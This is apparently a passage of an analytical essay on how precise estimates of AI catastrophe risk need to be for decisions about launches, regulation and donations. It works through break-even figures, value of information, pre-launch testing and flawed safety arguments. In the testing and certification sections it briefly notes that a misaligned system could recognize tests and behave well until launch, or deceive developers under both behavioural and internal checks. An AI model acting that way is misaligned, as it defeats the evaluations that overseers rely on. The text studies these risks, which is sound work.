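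Recent budgets fit this description. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organization committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Its main reasons are that transformative AI may arrive sooner than expected and that AI safety organizations need time to prepare for a possible wave of new donations. It does not cite a probability of catastrophe. Over the same period, it raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, again mainly because it expects more money later. AI also affects this second decision, since safe transformative AI could make the world so rich that poor countries need less aid. A dollar for malaria nets may therefore do more good now than in ten years.

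The strongest argument for splitting the money is that some values have no common unit. People who disagree about how much a chicken's suffering matters can't settle the disagreement by collecting data. Choosing between malaria and AI doesn't raise this problem, at least for a donor who wants to save people alive today, because both causes serve that goal. Much of the remaining uncertainty is about p and the effectiveness of safety work, which are questions of fact.

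A split still protects a donor against being badly wrong. In the example, $100 million saves 20,000 lives if it all goes to health charities. If it all goes to AI safety, it saves an average of 80,000 if p is 10% and 8,000 if p is 1%. An equal split saves an average of 50,000 in the first case and 14,000 in the second, so it is never the best or the worst of the three choices. A donor who thinks 1% and 10% equally likely would save the most lives on average by giving everything to AI safety, since the average risk is 5.5%. Coefficient Giving accepts that its approach won't maximize its impact by any single standard.

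Within a worldview, Coefficient Giving relies more on calculation. Its chief executive writes in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it has tried to make the last dollar spent do equal good within causes and sometimes across them. But on AI, he describes spreading funding across projects that seem useful in many possible futures, which doesn't require a single estimate of p.

80,000 Hours comes closer to using the overall probability of catastrophe, since its framework converts a reduction in extinction risk directly into points. But 80,000 Hours tells readers that estimating scale to within a factor of ten is enough. That is precise enough when one cause is a thousand times better than another, but not in the malaria comparison, where probabilities of 1% and 10% lead to opposite conclusions.

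The research organization Rethink Priorities tries to make such comparisons more systematic. Its *Worldview Investigations* describes work on cost-effectiveness, risk and trade-offs between present and future people. A model that measures every cause in one unit has to include p, or the reduction in p that a project achieves, but its result also depends on how much weight it gives to future people and animals.

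The forum contributor Froolow, quoted in *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, advises funders to prepare separate strategies for a high-risk world and a low-risk world instead of one strategy for a middling risk. This makes sense when different safety projects would work in each world. A funder choosing only between AI safety and malaria can use the average risk, as long as the money would remove the same share of the risk in both worlds.

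### Whether a high risk makes the future less worth saving

People often argue for work on existential risk by stressing how high the risk is. They assume that a higher risk is more important to reduce, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023). David Thorstad, the philosopher in the title, thinks this can be a mistake, because if the risk stays high, a future that we save today will probably be lost later.

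Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, begins with a simple model developed by Toby Ord and Tom Adamczewski. It assumes, like the constant-risk calculation in the discussion of *Astronomical Waste*, that every century carries the same risk r and is worth v if humanity survives it. Surviving this century is then worth v/r in total, so removing a share f of this century's risk is worth

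fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out, so removing a tenth of it is worth the same whether r is high or low. If r is one in six, removing a tenth adds a one in 60 chance of gaining six centuries, and if r is 1%, it adds a one in 1,000 chance of gaining 100 centuries. The expected gain is ten years in both cases.

This challenges the importance of p more seriously than the cancellation between two safety projects does, because p also drops out of the comparison between safety work and malaria nets, though only for donors who count future people. Of the total gain fv, frv comes in this century and rises with the risk, while the remaining f(1 − r)v comes in later centuries and falls as the risk rises. A donor who cares only about people alive today counts only the first part, so a higher p still strengthens their case for safety work.

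The argument also doesn't show that safety work is worth little. If the world's population stays at 8 billion and every year of life counts equally, removing one ten-thousandth of this century's risk is worth 80 million years of life. If that reduction costs $100 million, each year of life costs $1.25, far below the $100 that Coefficient Giving will pay. Thorstad concludes that reducing existential risk may be valuable but perhaps not astronomically so.

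The main reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which says that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Let p be the risk this century and r the risk in every later century. Removing a share f of this century's risk is then worth

fp × v/r,

and p matters again. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of a one-in-six risk this century.

| Risk in each later century | Value of removing a tenth of this century's risk |
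|---|---|
| One in six | 10 years |
| 1% | About 170 years |
| 0.1% | About 1,700 years |
| One in a million | About 1.7 million years |

The dangerous period also has to be short. If each of the ten centuries after this one carries a one-in-six risk, humanity has a 16% chance of surviving them all, and the last two figures fall to about a sixth of their size.

Thorstad doubts that the evidence supports such a fall in risk. According to a summary of his *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, he also argues that many calculations greatly exaggerate the value of reducing risk because they ignore how risk accumulates over time. For example, a project this century could add one percentage point to humanity's chance of lasting a billion years only if the risk in later centuries averages less than about one in two million per century. If the risk were higher, humanity would have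 less than a 1% chance of lasting that long even if it were certain to survive this century.

The most direct argument for a time of perils relies on AI. A superintelligence that shared human goals might prevent other catastrophes, and Thorstad mainly questions arguments that don't rely on AI. But a donor who uses this argument has to believe both that AI is very dangerous now and that it could later make humanity almost perfectly safe.

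### One donor's chance of making a difference

Even if the overall risk is high, one donor is very unlikely to prevent a catastrophe. In the cost-per-life example, if the risk is 10%, a $5,000 gift has a 1 in 2 billion chance of preventing extinction. On average it saves four lives, while the same gift to a health charity saves one. But the donor will almost certainly save nobody, and many people would find it strange to choose that over saving a child.

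A small donation to a health charity also has only a small chance of saving a life. A malaria net costs about $6, and at $5,500 per life saved, it takes more than 900 nets to save one person, so any given net probably saves nobody. Thousands of nets will almost certainly save some people, but thousands of gifts to AI safety could easily make no difference to whether an AI catastrophe happens, because they all bear on that same event.

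Both organizations mostly judge projects by their average result. 80,000 Hours scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certainty of solving a tenth of it. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* treats a 10% chance of a return of 30,000 times the cost as equal to a near-certain return of 3,000 times. A funder that makes hundreds of such bets can expect some to succeed. It is less clear that the same reasoning holds for a chance of 1 in 2 billion.

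One way to avoid betting on such chances is to ignore any below, say, one in a million. With the example's numbers, whether a donation counts under that rule oddly depends on how many people split it. A foundation that gives $100 million at a 10% risk has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction, so its gift counts. If 20,000 people give $5,000 each, they fund the same work with the same effect, but under the rule each should treat their own gift as worthless. This would be true even if catastrophe were certain, because each gift would still have only a 1 in 200 million chance of preventing it.

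It makes more sense to look at what all donors achieve together, in which case the overall risk matters. If the $1.85 billion expected in 2026 were as effective as the money in the example, it would lower the probability of extinction by about 1 in 5,400 at a 10% risk. Societies often pay to remove dangers of that size. If the risk were one in a million, the same money would lower the probability by only 1 in 540 million, and a donor could reasonably object that the combined effort was very unlikely to make a difference.

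Caution can favor either cause, depending on what a donor is cautious about. Donors who want to be confident they helped should give to a health charity. Those who most want to avoid the worst outcome for the world may prefer to reduce the risk of extinction, though they will probably never know whether their gift made a difference.

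## How precise the estimate must be

A donor who would switch from malaria nets to AI safety if the risk of catastrophe were at least 2.5% doesn't need to know whether it is 10% or 40%, because the choice is the same either way. An estimate is precise enough for a decision once it falls clearly on one side of the break-even figure. Further research into the risk is useful for that decision only if it might move the estimate to the other side.

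### What it is worth to learn the risk

The value of information is how much better we expect a decision to turn out if we learn something first. Suppose again that success is worth 100 and not launching is worth 95, so the break-even risk is 5%. A government thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 20%. The average risk is 10.5%, which makes launching worth 89.5, so the government should not launch.

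Now suppose researchers could tell the government the true risk before it decides. If the risk is 1%, launching is worth 99, a gain of 4 over not launching. If the risk is 20%, the government doesn't launch, as it wouldn't have anyway. Learning the risk therefore brings an even chance of gaining 4, which is worth 2, or 2% of the value of success. But if the risk is either 8% or 20%, the government shouldn't launch in either case, so learning which is true is worth nothing.

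For someone who would otherwise hold back, the general formula is

value of information = G × the average of (p* − p),

where any case with p above p* counts as zero. For someone who would otherwise launch, p and p* change places.

Real studies can be wrong, and even a small chance of error can greatly lower their value. Suppose a study is right 90% of the time. If its result is 1%, there is a one in ten chance that the risk is 20%, so the average risk is 2.9% and the government launches. This study is worth 1.05, about half as much as certainty. A study that is right 75% of the time is worth nothing, because after a result of 1% the average risk is 5.75%, which is too high to launch.

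Small errors near the break-even figure usually do little harm. A government that wrongly launches at a 6% risk loses only 1, while one that wrongly launches at 20% loses 15. Errors can do more damage when the risk recurs. In Jones's model, for example, raising the annual risk from 1% to 2% means the planner should never start the AI.

### Which choices the current estimates settle

The next table compares three estimates from the start of this discussion with the break-even figures worked out since. The expert panel's median under slow progress was 2%, the median in AI Impacts' latest survey of researchers was 10%, and Irving's estimate was about 50%. These estimates describe different events, so the comparison is rough. The break-even figures for enforcement, a halt and donations also depend on invented inputs.

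| Decision | Break-even risk | At 2% | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, Growiec and Prettner, γ = 1.5 | 0.28% | No | No | No |
| Launch, HSE's limit for the public over a lifetime | 0.8% | No | No | No |
| Delay for two years, Binder's rule | 1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spend public money, Jones's model with every year's cost counted | 2.4% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give to AI safety instead of malaria nets | 2.5% | No | Yes | Yes |
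| Enforce a ban that halves the risk, with a 5% chance of war | 3% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Launch, Jones, γ = 2, AI brings only wealth | 4.9% | Yes | No | No |
| Halt, if careful development would halve the risk | 18% | No | No | Yes |
| Delay for two years, Bostrom, risk falls 10% a year | 21% | No | No | Yes |
| Launch, Jones, γ = 2, mortality halved | 29% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Launch now or never, Bostrom's main assumptions | 61% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

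The estimates lead to the same choice on only four of the eleven decisions, those with the lowest and highest break-even figures. Someone who accepts HSE's limit or Growiec and Prettner's assumptions can oppose a launch whether they put the probability at 2% or 50%. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival can support a two-year delay at either figure.

The other seven decisions need a better estimate, but not a very exact one. For four of them, it is enough to know whether the risk is closer to 2% or 10%, and for the other three, whether it is closer to 10% or 50%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could be wrong by a factor of three and still be right to support the ban in the table. harsimony was willing to do without roughly that level of precision.

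### When an average is enough

Someone who makes a single choice by expected value needs only the average risk, provided no more evidence will arrive before the choice. Suppose a launch is worth 100 without a catastrophe and 0 with one, and the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 20%. The launch is worth 99 at the lower risk and 80 at the higher, which averages to 89.5. It would be worth the same if the risk were known to be 10.5%.

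The estimate has to be the average risk, not the most typical figure. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates estimates the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. He argues that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. But suppose there is a 60% chance that the risk is 1% and a 40% chance that it is 25%. The median is 1%, while the average is 10.6%. If the break-even risk is 5%, someone who launched because the median was below it would lose 5.6 on average. Bates's advice is more useful if we can find out which case we are in before launching, since we would most likely find that the risk is low.

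Averages are also unreliable when people know very little. Someone might spread their belief evenly over every power of ten from one in a billion up to certainty. Their median is about 1 in 30,000 and their average is 4.8%. If their range stops at 10% instead of 100%, the average falls to 0.5%. Nearly all of the average comes from the top of the range, where they have the least evidence.

If the danger recurs each year, the estimate should average the total risk over the whole period rather than the yearly risk. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 20% and stays the same for ten years. The chance of surviving all ten years is 90% in the first case and 11% in the second, for an average of 51%. Compounding the average yearly risk of 10.5% would give only 33%.

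The spread of the estimate matters if evidence will arrive in time to change the decision, because a wide spread leaves more to learn. It also matters to anyone who dislikes unknown probabilities. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg pointed out that many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. Suppose the risk of a launch is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. The average is 4%, below the break-even risk of 5%, but someone who dislikes unknown probabilities enough to give the 7% more than two-thirds of the weight would decide against launching. Such a person shouldn't always favor caution about AI, however, since the chance of a war or pandemic without superintelligence is also unknown.

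### Testing the system before launch

Bostrom models evidence that arrives during a pause. Developers have a system capable enough to launch, but they don't know how dangerous it is. The risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work gradually lowers the risk, and the developers test the system each time this work has removed another 20% of the remaining risk. The probability that a system fails a test equals its risk at that moment, so a system with a 5% risk passes 95% of the time.

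These tests separate "clearly terrible" systems from "not obviously terrible" ones. Leaving aside the effect of safety work, a single pass lowers the average risk from 50% to about 20%, and a single failure raises it to about 80%.

The developers can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. The safer system passes a test 90% of the time and the other passes 80% of the time, so a single pass is only weak evidence that the risk is the lower one. Starting from even odds, they would need 25 passes in a row to become 95% sure of that. In Bostrom's schedule, safety work would have removed over 99% of the original risk by the 25th test, so the developers would have made the system safe long before they knew whether its original risk was 10% or 20%.

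The best plan in this model is to launch early if the system keeps passing its tests and wait if it keeps failing. Testing sometimes shortens the expected wait and sometimes lowers the risk at launch. Bostrom finds that testing adds only a little expected value, partly because he assumes the tests are infrequent and insensitive. He warns that testing helps only if the people in charge let the results affect their decision.

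The tests would be most useful to someone whose break-even risk is near 50%. A few passes would not be enough for someone whose break-even risk is 5%. The model assumes that dangerous systems usually fail the tests. If a misaligned system could recognize a test and behave well until launch, a pass would be much less reassuring.

### The case against using these estimates at all

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) accept that a 10% risk over a few decades would make AI a top priority. But they argue that nobody has a good enough reason to believe that figure or any other.

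They consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened before. Harm from today's AI is a poor substitute. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that there have been too few deaths from AI to establish a trend, and that a trend would describe current systems instead of the future ones people worry about. The second way is to calculate from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones, but no comparable theory covers AI.

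That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. Forecasters with strong track records gave a median of 0.38%. The participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, with little success.

A good track record doesn't tell us whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are equally accurate, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which is better using a common scoring method. Someone could greatly exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates are too high because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it.

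Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, so whoever wants restrictions has to justify the probability behind them. They advise governments to reject limits on AI development and choose policies that help across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one.

One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can say that restrictions are likely to increase it. The reader also asked why policies should have to work if the risk is negligible but not have to work if it is high.

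The rule in the earlier example, which halves the risk but gives up benefits worth 5, is worthwhile if p is above 10%. Yet it fails Narayanan and Kapoor's test even when p is 50%, because it would do nothing useful if p were zero. Fire insurance would fail for the same reason. A government that rejects the rule without estimating p is implicitly assuming that p is below 10%.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that decision-makers can't avoid working with imprecise and contested probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options. It gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of danger without large statistical trials to rely on.

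Narayanan and Kapoor could still say that the government should need a better reason to forbid something than to allow it. That principle is reasonable when people mostly endanger themselves, but it is weaker here because a developer who launches superintelligence also imposes on everyone else the contested belief that the launch is safe enough.

Their evidence is a stronger argument against false precision. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends using forecasts to prepare for several possible futures and linking them to particular choices. A government could compare its options at 1%, 10% and 50%, as in the table above, and look for one that does reasonably well at all three.

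### Why very small risks are hard to certify

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) proposes developing AI slowly until existential risk is negligible, for example below 0.001% (1 in 100,000) per century. The estimates above are far higher, so it is easy to show that this limit rules out a launch today. It would be much harder to show that a future system meets such a strict limit.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why. A safety report gives the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The actual probability also includes the chance that the argument is flawed:

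P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

In one example, a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

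For AI the correction could be larger, because many experts think catastrophe is quite likely unless something prevents it. Suppose a developer argues that the risk is 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 10% if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the claimed risk and ten times the proposed limit of 1 in 100,000. To meet the limit, the chance of a flaw would have to be below about 1 in 11,000.

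Few arguments are that reliable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Their most worrying example is a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York. The analysis took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion per year. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the analysis relied too heavily on the Earth's survival so far, since nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. Their corrected analysis put the risk even lower, but the operators hadn't known that when they switched the machine on.

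*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme case, in which a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. When an estimate is that low, almost all of the risk comes from the chance that the physicist was mistaken.

Independent arguments help because they are less likely to all be flawed. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Physicists defended the Large Hadron Collider this way, arguing that tiny black holes would evaporate, that any stable ones would probably keep an electric charge that made them easier to stop, and that if both arguments failed, the survival of very dense stars showed that black holes would grow too slowly to matter. AI developers could combine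 behavioral tests with studies of a system's internal workings. But if a system could deceive developers under both methods, the arguments wouldn't be independent.

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't rule out ordinary actions such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that dropping one won't destroy the world. There is no plausible way for it to do so, and *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster. Superintelligence is different because it could plausibly destroy the world.

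The correction hardly matters for large risks. An error term of one in 100,000 raises a 10% risk only to about 10.001%. Someone with a break-even risk of 5% therefore needs a much less reliable safety argument than someone with a break-even risk of one in 100,000. The first person could accept a claimed risk of 3% even if the argument had a one in ten chance of being flawed and the risk would be 20% if it were, because the total would be 4.7%.

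### Attempts to calculate the risk

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of an accident by breaking it into smaller failures, such as a stuck valve or a loss of power, and combining their probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to do something similar for AI. The method fits AI poorly because it requires engineers to list the possible failures in advance, and general-purpose AI can fail in too many ways to list. The European Union's code of practice calls for companies to use "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on what those are.

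One approach uses Bayesian networks, diagrams of causes and effects in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this to cyberattacks. It estimates the harm attackers would do without AI and then how much AI increases that harm, using numbers from human experts and language models. The result could help a government decide which defences to strengthen, but it estimates only the change in harm from one kind of misuse, not the overall probability of catastrophe.

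Where data are missing, these models still rely on expert judgment. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicized failure. Breaking the problem into parts doesn't remove such errors, though it makes them easier to find.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts with the failures nobody has thought of. It proposes that one team write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how damaging each would be. An agency would combine the estimates, publish them and commission another story. The idea has a precedent in American terrorism insurance, where the government has given insurers the street corner, radioactive material and wind speed for an imagined car bomb in Atlanta and asked them to estimate their losses.

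*Dark Speculation* offers a method for estimating the risk of AI catastrophe but gives no figure. Carpenter and colleagues hope the method will temper both complacency and overreaction, since a story with specific details is easier to judge than a vague fear. But the total risk it produces can include only disasters that somebody has imagined. Suppose the underwriters give ten non-overlapping extinction scenarios a 0.6% chance each. If they are right, the overall risk is at least 6%, which is enough to reject a launch when the break-even risk is 5%. If they instead give each scenario 0.1%, the total is 1%, but this doesn't show that the launch is safe enough, because scenarios nobody wrote might add more than four percentage points.

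A rule may also need only a one-sided estimate. The AI Futures Project has suggested limiting each company to a 1% existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator could guarantee a similar limit without delaying development by more than a year, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. The answer depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

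In Gan's scenario, safety research has to cut the final system's risk by a factor of about 57. At the assumed productivity, this would take at least 17.2 months with all of a company's computing power. Development would take 18 months at full speed, or 30 with the permitted delay. Safety research must therefore be at least 57% as productive as assumed (17.2/30). Gan's proposed policy, which puts safety research first and then repeats the normal path of development, works if productivity is at least about 69% of the assumed level. A regulator who was confident that productivity met this threshold wouldn't need to know whether it was 80% or 200% of the assumed level.

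Better evidence would still reduce the loss to customers. If the regulator can rely only on the minimum, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If it knows that research is as productive as assumed, the loss can fall to 4.1%. At the minimum, the policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Both figures depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments. Even if the figures are right, someone with a break-even risk of 5% should reject the policy if not building the system is still an option.
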